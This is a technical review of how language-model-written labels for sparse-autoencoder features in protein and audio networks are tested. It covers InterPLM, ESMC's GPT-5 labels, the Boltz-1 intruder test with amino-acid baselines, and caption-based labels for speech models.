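A label can score well even when its feature has no matching annotation. The glycosyltransferase feature in the table, f/9047, also has no matching Swiss-Prot concept, but its label scored 0.80. Simon and Zou matched features only to annotations that they could assign to residues, whereas Claude also read names, families and descriptions of function. Most glycosyltransferases are recognizable from that text. This may also explain why the quality of a feature's match to Swiss-Prot had a correlation of only 0.11 with its label's score across features. Simon and Zou take the weak correlation as a sign that Claude can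 describe features whether or not they fit an annotation, but a feature without a matching annotation may still be active on proteins whose names suggest what it detects.

Some Swiss-Prot annotations are missing by mistake. One protein strongly activated a feature for the Nudix box but, unlike every other protein that did so, had no Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. InterPro, another database, lists the motif for that protein. A test based on Swiss-Prot alone would count this activation as a false positive. Claude might also have predicted a low activation because the Swiss-Prot entry did not mention the motif, which would have lowered the score of a correct label.

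### How much of the score comes from the label

In the text procedure, the simulator receives the label and the network's input text. In InterPLM, the predictor also receives each test protein's Swiss-Prot entry, a description written by a biologist. The score therefore measures how well the label and the entry together predict the activation.

The entries could produce a good score even without a label, because Claude receives all the test proteins in one table and fills in their activations together. If the ten proteins with the strongest activations belong to one family, and the others are unrelated to it and to each other, Claude could guess that the largest family in the table activates the feature. In the idealized test set above, this guess alone would give a correlation of 0.75. The right family will often be less obvious in real test sets, because weakly active proteins may belong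 to the same family or to several others. Running several versions of the test would help to show how often the guess works.

| What the predictor receives | What the score would measure |
|---|---|
| Entries and the correct label | The published result |
| Entries and no label | How far Claude can guess from the proteins alone |
| Entries and an unrelated feature's label | Whether any fluent label would do |
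| Entries and the label of a similar feature | Whether the label is specific to its feature |
| Sequences and the correct label, without entries | Whether the label describes something that Claude can find in the sequence |

Simon and Zou report only the first of these. The second, Claude's score without a label, is the most direct baseline for the label's contribution, because the correct label should improve on it. An unrelated label, the control that Ferrando and colleagues used for images, is a useful addition, but it could mislead Claude and push the score below what Claude would get from the entries alone. The comparison would then overstate how much the correct label helps.

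Removing the entries would not fairly test the existing labels. Claude wrote those labels after being told that the predictor would have the entries and that the description should be as concise as possible. It could therefore refer to an annotation without explaining how to recognize the property in a sequence. Claude would have to write new labels for a test on sequences alone.

The entries probably help most with features that respond to one protein family, since the family often appears in the protein's name. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found both such features and more generic ones in ESM-2. A single median over all features could hide a large difference between the two groups.

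Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, also used Claude to interpret features of ESM-2. According to MIT News, their autoencoder spread the information in 480 neurons over 20,000 features. The researchers also compared features with the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do and where in the cell they do it. This comparison does not depend on Claude's reading of a protein's entry, so it is separate evidence that a feature follows a known biological category. But it does not confirm the wording of Claude's label, which may be narrower or broader than the matching term.

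### 16,384 labels from GPT-5 agents

In May 2026, Biohub (2026), a nonprofit research organization, announced ESMC, a protein language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* describes an SAE for layer 60 of the largest version, which has 6 billion parameters. The SAE has 16,384 features, of which 64 can be active on each residue, and Biohub provides a description of every feature.

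In the ESMC preprint, *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a group of GPT-5 agents wrote these descriptions. According to Yoo's slides on the preprint, the agents started with the Swiss-Prot proteins that activated a feature most, along with their functional annotations and local structure. They proposed a description, tested it and revised it, using several splits of the data and holding out some proteins for checking. The final description has a summary, an account of where the feature is active and example proteins.

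Neither the slides nor Biohub's model card gives a score for the labels, so there is no figure to compare with InterPLM's 0.72. The questions about InterPLM also apply here. An agent that reads a held-out protein's functional annotations may confirm that a description fits the protein family without testing the details.

A single description may also be too simple for a feature. Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined 24 features from an autoencoder for the same layer and plotted the residues on which each was strongly active. For some features, the residues formed separate groups with different annotations. Goodfire describes its labels for these groups as "held-out co-occurrence, not causal claims".

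In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the SAE features to classify microbial enzymes by the type of reaction they speed up. They represented each enzyme by its 64 most active features and trained a simple classifier on 3,894 enzymes. The classifier chose the correct type, out of 161, for 78.9% of another 974 enzymes. A classifier based on three-letter pieces of the sequence was right for 57.3%, and BLASTp, a standard search for similar sequences, was right for 80.5%. Adding how strongly each feature activated raised the feature-based classifier's accuracy to 85.6%.

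These results are evidence about the features but don't test GPT-5's labels, because the classifier receives only which features are active and how strongly. Shuffling all 16,384 descriptions would not change its accuracy. Hu and colleagues used the descriptions afterwards to explain which biological properties distinguish one class of enzymes from another. For hydrolases, enzymes that use water to break chemical bonds, the most informative feature's description was of the arrangement of residues that carries out this reaction in many of them.

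This agreement is encouraging, but the test isn't independent because GPT-5 wrote the descriptions with access to Swiss-Prot annotations, and the enzymes and their classes also came from Swiss-Prot. The feature also explains only a small part of the classification. Its mutual information with the class is 0.025, less than 5% of the information needed to tell whether an enzyme in this collection is a hydrolase. A sensible description of this one feature therefore does little to explain why the classifier chose a class for a particular enzyme.

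Another use depends much more directly on the labels. Sal Candido, who helped develop ESMC, says in the Benchling interview *Behind the Model* that an agent can often make good guesses about an uncharacterized protein from the descriptions of its active features. He adds that the preprint does not explore this in depth. Guessing from descriptions would be a good test of the labels as a set. Researchers could take proteins with known functions, give an agent only the descriptions of their active features, and ask it to guess the functions. If the labels are informative, the agent should do much worse when the test is repeated with descriptions of other features.

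### Matching features to annotations without a language model

Researchers can also label a feature without a language model, by searching for the Swiss-Prot annotation that best matches its activations. The label is then an existing, defined category, and scoring it requires no judge. Simon and Zou did this for 433 kinds of annotation, selecting matches on 25,000 proteins and checking them on another 25,000.

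Ordinary F1 was too strict for this purpose because many annotations cover long stretches of a protein. One feature is active on only two residues in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of residues long. It is never active elsewhere, so its precision is perfect, but its recall over residues is 0.011 and its F1 is about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead count a domain as found if the feature is active anywhere in it. The feature is active in all 45 domains in the test set, so its recall and F1 both rise to 1.

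The adjusted F1 gives credit to features that pick out one part of a domain, but it makes "tyrosine recombinase domain" look like a perfect label even though that label describes only where the two residues are found. Claude could in principle write a more exact label, but the extra detail would not raise the label's score in the test of Claude's labels, which involves predicting only one value per protein.

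At an F1 threshold of 0.5, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched an annotation, compared with at most 46 neurons. Even in the best layer, about three quarters of the features had no match. When Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained new SAEs, no feature matched a biological annotation, but hundreds each matched a single kind of amino acid. A feature that tracks an amino acid can therefore come directly from the input rather than from anything the network learned about proteins.

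In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained a chat model, also called RumiFold, to predict the structure of proteins and answer questions about them, using ESMC's final layer as input. Its SAEs have 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. Lu and colleagues compared the features with 562 annotations of residues and 8,714 of whole proteins, such as families and functions.

That makes about 152 million possible pairs of a feature and an annotation, so some will match well by chance. Lu and colleagues therefore accept a label only if the feature predicts the annotation on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary does. The untrained dictionary is an SAE of the same size before any training, like the one Klotz and colleagues used for images. Comparing against it tests whether training the SAE found better features than an arbitrary set would contain, whereas InterPLM's shuffled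 network tests whether the matches depend on what the protein model learned.

By this rule, 13.7% of the features in the final version of RumiFold got a label, compared with 1.1% in the untrained dictionary. If accidental matches are equally common in the trained SAE, they account for about one label in twelve. Most of the labeled features detect a family or domain and are active on a few residues in each member. Only about one in a hundred features is specific to a kind of residue. One of these detects the histidines that bind ubiquinone, a molecule that carries electrons in cells, with an F1 of 0.96.

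Lu and colleagues trained an SAE directly on the ESMC activity that RumiFold receives, with the same number of features as Biohub's SAE and the same limit of 64. Under this rule, only 21.3% of its features got a label. By contrast, GPT-5 described all 16,384 features in Biohub's SAE, and the eleven largest categories that Hu and colleagues list, including binding sites, structural motifs and domains, contain 98% of them.

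Most of GPT-5's descriptions may still be correct despite this comparison, because the two SAEs come from different layers and a correct description can combine or refine annotations in a way that no single category matches. Lu and colleagues also count every missing annotation as evidence against a match, so their figures are probably too low. But their rule can leave a feature unlabeled, which makes the labels it does assign more informative. Agents asked to describe every feature need a comparable way to reject a description. Testing them on features from an untrained dictionary would show how often they find a convincing description for an arbitrary direction.

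As with annotated photographs, matching can find only what someone has already annotated. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) relies on annotations even more, by using them during training. It assigns some features to chosen concepts in advance and trains them to be active on proteins with the corresponding annotations, leaving the other features free to represent anything else. The assigned features have labels from the start, but the others still need them, and a motif like the one behind f/8386 would have to appear among those others.

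## Boltz-1: a labeling test passed by reading off amino acids

In the protein tests described so far, a low score could come from a problem with the feature, the label or the judge, and a high score could come from the database entries that the judge read. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, try to separate these possibilities. They first test whether a feature's examples share a recognizable pattern, without using a label. A language model then writes the label, and a short program, instead of a second language model, checks it against recorded facts about the proteins. They also tested their own judge and found that a rule using only the highlighted amino acids did slightly better.

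### The network and the sample

Boltz-1 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, alone or bound to other molecules. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an open-source model that follows the general design of AlphaFold3 and is about as accurate. A part of the network called the trunk processes a protein's amino-acid sequence and an alignment of related sequences. Another part, the diffusion module, then starts from random atom positions and refines them step by step into a structure.

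The SAEs come from a companion study, *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary* (Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues, 2026). It found that a simple classifier can identify the amino acid at each position almost perfectly from the trunk's output (F1 of 0.996), but much less reliably from the diffusion module (0.66). Chemical properties such as disulfide bonds, which link two cysteines, were also easier to identify from the trunk. Jedryszek and Crook therefore studied the trunk, and chose layer 20 of 48. The SAE for that layer has 2,048 features, and 256 of them can be active on each residue.

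They ran the network on Swiss-Prot proteins with 196,175 residues in total. They counted a feature as active on a residue only if its activation was at least 60% of the feature's maximum. They drew 150 features from those that were active fairly rarely, and 141 passed a screen that removed features active almost everywhere or in fewer than ten proteins.

### Four true windows and one false

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, developed the intruder test for SAE features in language models, adapting it from an older task in which people pick the word that does not belong in a list. Their version has four texts that activate the feature about equally strongly and one that does not, so random guessing is right 20% of the time.

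The test needs no label because the four true examples already show the pattern. The judge only has to notice what the examples share, even if it is hard to put into words, so a clumsy label cannot lower the score. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features and were right 65% of the time. Their accuracy on each feature correlated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at 0.84.

Jedryszek and Crook built the protein version as follows.

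1. They take four stretches of 33 residues, called windows, from four proteins. Each is centered on the feature's strongest activation in that protein, and all four come from the same tenth of the activation range.
2. They take a fifth window, the intruder, from another protein, centered on a place where a different feature is strongly active.
3. They highlight the residues on which the feature is active in the four true windows. In the intruder, they highlight the same positions as in another true window that the judge does not see.
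4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the five windows in random order, with each protein's name and up to five nearby Swiss-Prot annotations. It reasons briefly and names the intruder.

Each feature went through 24 to 54 trials, 5,640 in total. A feature passes if the judge is right in at least half of its trials. This threshold is strict, since the judge did significantly better than chance on 61 of the 141 features but only 17 passed.

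Copying the intruder's highlights from a true window keeps their positions from revealing which window is the intruder. Paulo and Belrose highlighted random tokens in their intruders. In the protein test, the center of a true window is always highlighted, but random highlights would often miss the center of the intruder. Jedryszek and Crook calculate that picking the window with an unhighlighted center, without reading any amino acids, would have been right 80% of the time. With copied highlights, a rule that uses only their positions is right 20.4% of the time, close to chance.

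This weakness also occurs in tests of text features. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of the language model GPT-2 small. Most activating texts in these tests are centered on the strongest activation. Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code and tried a rule that accepts an example whenever its middle token is marked. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

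### When 16 tokens are too few

In a pilot, nearly all the features scored close to chance. Jedryszek and Crook found this suspicious, so they built 20 control features with known answers, each detecting one kind of amino acid. These should have been easy for the judge, but its accuracy was only 0.17.

The cause was a 16-token limit on the judge's output, combined with a program that could not reliably find the answer in such a short reply. Raising the limit to 512 tokens increased accuracy on the same controls to 0.97. The wording of the prompt mattered much less, with accuracy ranging from 0.85 to 0.97 across four versions. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.86 even with the 16-token limit, because it tended to reply with just a number. Without the controls, the researchers could easily have concluded that the features had no pattern.

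| Features tested with the 512-token limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 that detect one kind of amino acid | 0.97 |
| 6 that best match structural or Swiss-Prot categories | 0.48 |
| 13 random features | 0.29 |
| Control with five windows from five different features | 0.17 |

The controls show that the judge can recognize a repeated amino acid, but they don't show that it can recognize a context, such as the end of a spiral stretch called a helix. They also leave some doubt about whether the 512-token limit is high enough. In the main test, the judge's replies averaged about 460 tokens, and Jedryszek and Crook note that replies about ambiguous features tended to reach the limit. Features with complicated patterns may therefore still have lost some points because the judge ran out of tokens.

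### A rule that only counts amino acids

The judge was right in 34.3% of all trials. Jedryszek and Crook compared the judge with three rules that use only the highlighted amino acids, not the surrounding sequence, the protein's name or the annotations.

| Judge or rule | Accuracy over 5,640 trials |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.343 |
| Which amino acids are highlighted | 0.363 |
| Which of nine chemical classes they belong to | 0.351 |
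| Which window lacks the most common highlighted amino acid | 0.326 |

The best rule beat the judge by 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.035). It also passed 16 of the 17 features that the judge passed.

The rules do well because of how the intruders are chosen. Suppose a feature is active only on histidines that bind zinc. All four true windows have a highlighted histidine, while the intruder's highlights fall on whatever amino acids happen to be at those positions. Only about 2.5% of the residues in this collection are histidines, so the judge can find the intruder by looking for the window without a highlighted histidine and doesn't need to consider zinc. Testing for zinc binding would require an intruder with a highlighted histidine that does not bind zinc.

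In 150 of the 5,640 trials, the intruder happened to have the same most common highlighted amino acid as the true windows. The judge was right in 15.3% of these, no better than guessing, compared with 34.6% in the other trials of the same features. The rules based on amino acids were right in 1 to 2%, because they usually pick a window whose amino acids look different, and in these trials that was a true one.

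These results show that passing this test is not evidence that the judge recognized a biological context. The judge must sometimes have used something other than the rules, because it was wrong less often than they were in the 150 matched trials. It was also more accurate when the intruder had an unusual number of highlights (0.48, versus 0.32 in other trials), a small clue that copying the highlights did not remove.

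The results also don't show that language models cannot recognize context in proteins. The judge was prompted to start from the simplest explanation, the literal identity of the amino acids, and that was enough in nearly all trials. The 150 matched trials are a poor test of this ability because they come from 93 features, most of which may have no clear context to find. Jedryszek and Crook recommend matching the intruder's amino acids on purpose in future tests.

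A feature that is active only on tryptophan follows a real pattern, so the judge is right to pass it. But such a pass may not be good evidence about features in general, and the test may miss other patterns. Jedryszek and Crook measure how closely a feature follows one amino acid by its residue precision, the share of its active residues that are its most common amino acid. Of the 25 features with a residue precision of at least 50%, 14 passed, compared with only one of the 111 with a lower precision. (The other five features were active on too few residues to measure, and two of them passed.) Some of the 110 lower-precision features that failed may respond to a position in the folded protein that different amino acids can occupy. The judge was given a stretch of letters and some annotations, but not the structure, so it could easily miss such a pattern.

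Amino-acid features may also reveal little about what a network has learned, because Simon and Zou's control with shuffled weights produced hundreds of them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that labels for features of randomly initialized language models often score about as well as labels for features of trained ones. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the score of the best rule that ignores the label. For the intruder test, the equivalent would be the best rule that ignores the context.

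### Two claims in one label

The same Claude model wrote the one-sentence feature labels in a separate step. For each label, it received windows on which the feature was active, grouped by activation strength, with the protein's name and up to six nearby annotations for each window. It had no access to the intruder test results, and the intruder judge never saw the labels.

Most of the labels combine two claims, one about the amino acid and one about its context. For example, "Histidine or cysteine that binds zinc" means that the feature is active on histidines and cysteines, especially those that bind zinc. Jedryszek and Crook tested these claims separately. Before computing any results, they matched each claim by hand to an amino acid, a Swiss-Prot annotation, a sequence motif or a type of local structure. They then used a short program to measure how much more often the claim was true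 where the feature was active than elsewhere.

The measure is called fold enrichment. For the context claim it is

$$\text{fold} = \frac{P(\text{context} \mid \text{feature active, named amino acid})}{P(\text{context} \mid \text{named amino acid})}$$

Both probabilities are calculated only over residues of the named amino acid. A fold of 1 means the context is as common where the feature is active as among all residues of that amino acid. A claim holds if the 95% confidence interval for the fold lies entirely above 1.

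Comparing with all residues instead would give misleadingly high values, because some amino acids are more common in certain contexts. *ZincBind*, a database of zinc-binding sites, lists 109,363 residues and water molecules that bind zinc, of which 69% are cysteines or histidines. Any feature that detects histidines will therefore often be active at zinc sites, even if zinc has no effect on it.

In an invented example, a collection has 100,000 residues, of which 250 (0.25%) bind zinc. It has 2,500 histidines, of which 125 (5%) bind zinc. Two features are each active on 100 histidines. The first responds to histidines regardless of context, so about 5 of its 100 bind zinc. The second is active more often on histidines at zinc sites, and 50 of its 100 bind zinc.

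| Feature | Share that binds zinc | Fold among all residues | Fold among histidines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any histidine | 5% | 5/0.25 = 20 | 5/5 = 1 |
| Mostly zinc-binding histidines | 50% | 50/0.25 = 200 | 50/5 = 10 |

The first feature shows no preference for zinc when measured against histidines, although it seems to be a good zinc detector when measured against all residues, with a fold of 20. The second feature still has a fold of 10 when measured against histidines.

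The real features show the same effect. For a label describing isolated cysteines, the context claim has a fold of 68.5 among all residues but only 1.28 among cysteines. In most cases the correct comparison reduced the fold without changing the verdict. The exception was a label about prolines at structural boundaries, whose context claim held among all residues but had a fold of 0.94 among prolines. That feature is active on 86.5% of all prolines, so no context claim about it could have a fold above 1/0.865, or about 1.16.

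### Which claims held

All 17 claims about amino acids held, with folds between 6.1 and 84.9. This is a weak test of the labels, because the explainer had seen the highlighted residues and only had to name them. Sixteen labels also had a context claim that the researchers could test, and 11 of those held. These are nine of the 17 labels, in shortened form:

| Label | Amino-acid fold | Context fold (95% interval) | Context claim |
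|---|---|---|---|
| Tryptophan, single or in tandem | 84.9 | none | not tested |
| Proline at structural boundaries | 18.2 | 0.94 (0.92 to 0.95) | fails |
| Leucine or isoleucine at the end of a helix | 7.0 | 0.77 (0.51 to 1.06) | fails |
| Glutamate at the start of a helix | 14.6 | 1.95 (0.70 to 3.47) | fails |
| Glycine in linkers and loops | 14.6 | 1.13 (1.07 to 1.19) | holds |
| Isolated cysteine | 53.7 | 1.28 (1.21 to 1.35) | holds |
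| Lysine or arginine at a binding or active site | 8.7 | 20.3 (12.8 to 29.6) | holds |
| Histidine or cysteine that binds zinc | 22.8 | 13.0 (9.2 to 18.1) | holds |
| Histidine in the HRD motif | 39.7 | 114 (68 to 178) | holds |

The count of 11 out of 16 combines very different results. The glycine claim holds because its confidence interval lies above 1, but the effect is tiny. About 68% of the glycines on which the feature is active are in loops, compared with about 60% of all glycines, so mentioning loops hardly improves the label. Some of the failures are inconclusive. Only seven of the glutamates on which that feature is active are at the start of a helix, too few to confirm or reject a twofold preference.

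Seven of the 17 features are graded: they are strongly active on some residues of their preferred amino acid and weakly active on many others. The other ten are restricted to particular contexts, and are active on at most 18% of the residues of their preferred amino acid even when the threshold is halved. Context claims held for nine of these ten, but for only two of the six graded features that had a testable claim. The explainer seems to have added a context to most of its labels whether or not the feature had one.

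An ordinary simulation test could also miss this difference. Jedryszek and Crook imagined a simulator that identifies the amino acid perfectly but doesn't use its context. On random windows, its median correlation with the true activations would be 0.68 for the graded features but only 0.08 for the context-restricted ones. On the usual mix of five top-activating and five random windows, the context-restricted median would rise to 0.47. A label that names only the amino acid could therefore score fairly well for a feature that stays inactive on most residues of that kind, much as "king in check" did in the chess example.

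### Zinc sites and the HRD motif

Four features have labels about zinc. Three passed the intruder test, and the fourth, feature 329, narrowly failed with an accuracy of 0.42. Among histidines and cysteines, annotated zinc sites are 13.0, 10.8 and 8.9 times as common where the three passing features are active, and 6.2 times as common where feature 329 is active (confidence interval 2.8 to 11.4). Feature 329 therefore failed the test even though its label has good support.

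Of the histidines and cysteines on which the best of the four features is active, 70% have a zinc annotation. For feature 329, only 33% do. Some of the rest may bind zinc but lack the annotation. Jedryszek and colleagues found missing helix annotations in the companion study. When a classifier predicted a helix that Swiss-Prot did not list, the predicted structure had a helix there in 90% of cases. They did not run the same check for zinc.

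The most specific label belongs to feature 1817, which is active on a histidine in the HRD motif, a sequence of histidine, arginine and aspartate in the active part of protein kinases. According to *Defining the Active Conformation of Typical Protein Kinase Domains*, the motif's first position is a histidine in 393 of the 437 human kinases that have catalytic activity. *Functional Role of Histidine in the Conserved His-x-Asp Motif* reports that replacing this histidine with arginine or phenylalanine abolished the activity of one human kinase, Aurora A.

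The collection contains 23 HRD sequences, and the feature is active on the histidine in nine of them. It is never active anywhere else in those proteins. The published figures imply that it is active on 17 histidines overall, so its label is correct for 9 of 17, a precision of 53%. The fold enrichment is as high as 114 because only about one histidine in 200 in the collection is in an HRD sequence. Measured against all residues, it would be 4,516, about 40 times higher, because the feature is also active more often on histidine than on other amino acids.

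The recall of 39% (9 of 23) may understate how well the feature detects kinases, because the program searched for the three letters in any protein. Arginine and aspartate each make up roughly 5.5% of the residues in Swiss-Prot, so among about 4,900 histidines the sequence should appear around 15 times by chance. Many of the 14 sequences that the feature did not activate on may therefore not be in kinases. Checking which of the 23 proteins are kinases would settle this.

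The label also calls the histidine catalytic, which the test did not check. In kinases, Swiss-Prot marks the motif's aspartate as the active site, while the histidine's role is largely structural. *Mutations in the Catalytic Loop HRD Motif Alter the Activity and Function* describes how the histidine links parts of the active enzyme. The explainer's input included the annotation for the aspartate next to the highlighted histidine, which may be where both the motif and the word "catalytic" came from.

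This raises the concern from InterPLM that the explainer and the test rely on the same database. Jedryszek and Crook repeated the tests without the proteins that the explainer had seen, and no verdict changed. When they also removed every other protein that had supplied a window for the feature, the HRD feature was active on only two of the remaining residues, too few for a test. A larger collection of kinases would give better evidence. It could also include kinases with tyrosine in place of the histidine, which would show whether the feature still follows the motif without the histidine.

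### Features that reappear when training is repeated

Testing every feature of a large SAE with a language model is expensive, so Jedryszek and Crook looked for a way to choose promising features in advance. They used the fact that an SAE's features depend partly on its seed, the random numbers with which its training starts. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared two large SAEs for the language model Llama 3 8B that differed only in their seeds, and found that the two SAEs shared just 30% of their features. In a smaller language model, features that reappeared with more seeds had labels with higher detection scores on average, but some features found with only one seed also had good labels.

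To measure how stable a feature is, Jedryszek and Crook pair the features of one SAE with those of two others trained with different seeds, one to one, so that paired directions are as similar as possible. The stability of feature *i* is

$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lvert\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_i)\rvert + \lvert\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}''_i)\rvert\right)$$

where **d**ᵢ is the feature's direction and **d**′ᵢ and **d**″ᵢ are its partners in the other two SAEs. A stability of 1 means that the same direction appeared every time. The filter keeps features with a stability of at least 0.5.

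The filter kept 17 of the 141 features. Seventeen features had passed the intruder test, and nine of those were among the ones the filter kept. That is a pass rate of 53% for the kept features, compared with 12% for the whole sample. With the filter, the researchers would have had to test 1.9 features for each one that passed instead of 8.3, and the cost per passing feature would have fallen from $1.69 to $0.33. But they would have missed the other eight features that passed.

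The filter discarded some of the features with the best-supported labels, including all four zinc features and the HRD feature, which have stabilities between 0.21 and 0.41. It kept six of the seven graded features but only three of the ten context-restricted ones. Only one feature it kept has a label about a functional site (lysines and arginines at binding or active sites), and that feature was so close to the threshold that the filter would have discarded it if one step of data preparation had been left out.

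The filter seems to favor features that cover most of one amino acid. Jedryszek and Crook examined 98 features in this layer with a residue precision of at least 50%. For each of the 18 amino acids that had more than one such feature, the feature that covered the largest share of that amino acid was stable. Only 29 of the other 78 features were stable. For example, all three SAEs found a general cysteine detector, but their more specialized features differed. Each SAE might instead have represented the same zinc information with a different mixture of features. Jedryszek and Crook tested this by comparing groups of related features and found no sign of it, but they had only five motif features to compare.

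The stable features in language models may be of a different kind. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found that stable features have better detection scores, but their labels are more often about phrases. The labels of unstable features more often mention surface details such as parts of words (39%, compared with 11% for stable features). In the Boltz-1 sample, the stable features were mostly the simple ones, so a stability filter that works well for text may discard the wrong features in a protein model.

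Residue precision was a better filter in this sample, and it requires only one SAE. Keeping the features with a residue precision of at least 50% left 25 to test, of which 14 passed. The 14 included all three zinc features that had passed the intruder test, as well as the feature for lysines and arginines at binding or active sites. The filter excluded the HRD feature because the researchers calculated residue precision only for features active on at least 20 residues.

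But the comparison favors residue precision, because the judge that decides which features pass also relies heavily on amino acids, and the researchers thought of this filter only after seeing the judge's results.

The savings from the stability filter also leave out the cost of training two more SAEs, which would probably exceed the $28.76 it cost to test all 141 features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim and Dasari, 2026) predicted the stability of language-model features from a single training run. That would reduce the cost, but the filter would still discard features like those for zinc.

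### Limits of the study

All the intruder results come from one layer of one model, one judge and 141 features. Jedryszek and Crook chose fairly rare features after an earlier comparison, mostly of frequent features, had found no difference between stable and unstable ones. The benefit of the stability filter may therefore be smaller for other features. No people took the intruder test. The judge never took the main test without the protein names and annotations, so the effect of that information on its accuracy is unknown.

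The researchers matched the labels to categories by hand, which would be slow for thousands of features and leaves room for judgment. They also could not test some claims. Several labels mention parts of a protein that sit in a cell membrane, but the annotations did not cover membranes.

The study also did not test whether Boltz-1 uses these features to predict structures. Enrichment shows only that a feature is active at zinc sites. In the companion study, Jedryszek and colleagues found a direction in the trunk that identified strands, the extended stretches of a protein chain, with an F1 of 0.78, but steering along it did not produce more strands in the predicted structures at any of the 13 layers they tried. Steering along a helix direction did increase the number of residues in helices. They suspect that the network stores information about strands in a separate part of the trunk that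 describes pairs of residues. Nobody has yet run a similar experiment on the zinc and HRD features.

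## Sound, gene activity and patient records: labels written from a translated input

Researchers usually have to convert sound, medical scans and gene activity into another form before a language model can describe them. When Chiaburu and colleagues replaced pictures with captions, their explainer could not label anything that the captions left out. An explainer for sound or scans can miss details in the same way, especially when it reads text written for another purpose. For gene activity, a label can also correctly name genes that are active together without showing which of them controls the others.

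### A conversation made of vowels

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained SAEs on two networks that process speech. Whisper transcribes recordings, and HuBERT learns by filling in hidden stretches of them. Both divide a recording into frames, 50 per second. Each SAE has 6,144 features, about 50 of which are active on a frame. The labels come from captions, in four steps:

1. The researchers take the recordings that activate a feature most and keep only the frames where its activation is above 0.1.
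2. They join these frames end to end and cut the result into two-second chunks.
3. A captioning model describes each chunk in words.
4. GPT-4o mini merges the captions into one label.

This produced labels such as "birds chirping", "guitar playing" and "ringing alarms", which were not among the recordings' annotations. It worked much less well for speech. A feature active on the sound "ba" got the label "a man is speaking", which is true of the recordings but far too broad.

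A feature for the vowel "A" shows how the method can produce a wrong label. The first two steps cut the vowel out of many recordings and splice the pieces together. If each vowel lasts a tenth of a second, a two-second chunk contains about 20 of them, from various people. Aparin and colleagues warn that the captioning model may mistake this for a dialogue between several speakers. Each original recording may have had only one speaker, so the dialogue would be a product of the splicing. GPT-4o mini cannot correct the mistake, because it receives the captions and not the sound. Adding more chunks would not help, since they would all be spliced the same way.

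Splicing also removes timing information. One HuBERT feature becomes active at the beginning of speech and another at the end. Recognizing a beginning requires the silence before it, but the method discards the frames on which the feature is inactive. Aparin and colleagues instead found these two features by averaging spectrograms, which show a sound's frequencies over time. Each spectrogram covered one second around an active frame. Most of the sound came after the center of the averaged spectrogram for the first feature, and before it for the second.

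The recordings can bias a label. Most of the test recordings were speech, so a feature for a rare sound may also have many weak activations on speech. If these exceed the threshold of 0.1, which the researchers chose by trial, speech will dominate the chunks and the label.

The paper gives no detection or simulation score for the caption labels, but it tests the features against phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish words. A program marked the phoneme at each moment of 1,000 recordings. A feature got a phoneme label if that phoneme filled more than half of the frames where the feature was active. On another 1,000 recordings, at least one active feature had the correct phoneme label on 92% of frames for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. The captions therefore missed information that the features carry.

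These percentages are less impressive than they look, because only one active feature needs a correct label. If all 50 active features had labels drawn at random from 40 phonemes, at least one would match about 72% of the time. The true chance level is probably lower, since many features have no phoneme label, but the test still doesn't measure how precise each label is.

### Whole clips and one-second clips

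Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, used whole recordings to label features in Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. For each feature, they ranked clips by its average activation multiplied by the share of the clip on which it was active. An audio language model captioned the top four clips, and a text model summarized what the captions had in common to produce the label. Experts who listened to the clips for 50 features rated the labels 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for labels of the network's original neurons. On a collection of everyday sounds with human tags, the labels had an F1 of 0.60.

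These results cover only the 5,000 features that Faisal and colleagues kept because their top clips were most alike according to CLAP, a network that matches sounds with text. They also used CLAP to decide which labels matched the human tags, so its errors could affect both the selection and the F1 score. The tags cover general sounds, not phonemes. A caption of a whole clip avoids the imaginary conversation, but it is still unlikely to isolate a vowel that lasts a tenth of a second.

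*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026) gives the explainer audio. It studies CosyVoice3, a system that turns text into speech. The system's language model takes a text and any instructions about the voice, then produces 25 speech tokens for each second of sound. A feature can be active on the text, the speech or both.

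The researchers sort features by their 20 strongest activations. If at least 80% are on speech tokens, the explainer, Gemini 3.0 Pro, receives one-second clips centered on the active tokens. If at most 20% are, it receives the text with the active token marked. For mixed features, it receives both. The prompt also includes clips from unrelated features for contrast.

Each label is based on the feature's five strongest activations, which leaves at most 15 of the 20 for testing. Gemini then receives the label and a shuffled set of examples, some from the feature and some from other features, and rates from 0 to 10 how well each example fits the label. The AUROC measures how well these ratings separate the feature's examples from the others, and chance is again 0.5.

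| Kind of feature | Evidence | AUROC in layer 20 | Range over tested layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Marked tokens | 0.921 | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| Speech | One-second clips | 0.653 | 0.65 to 0.72 |
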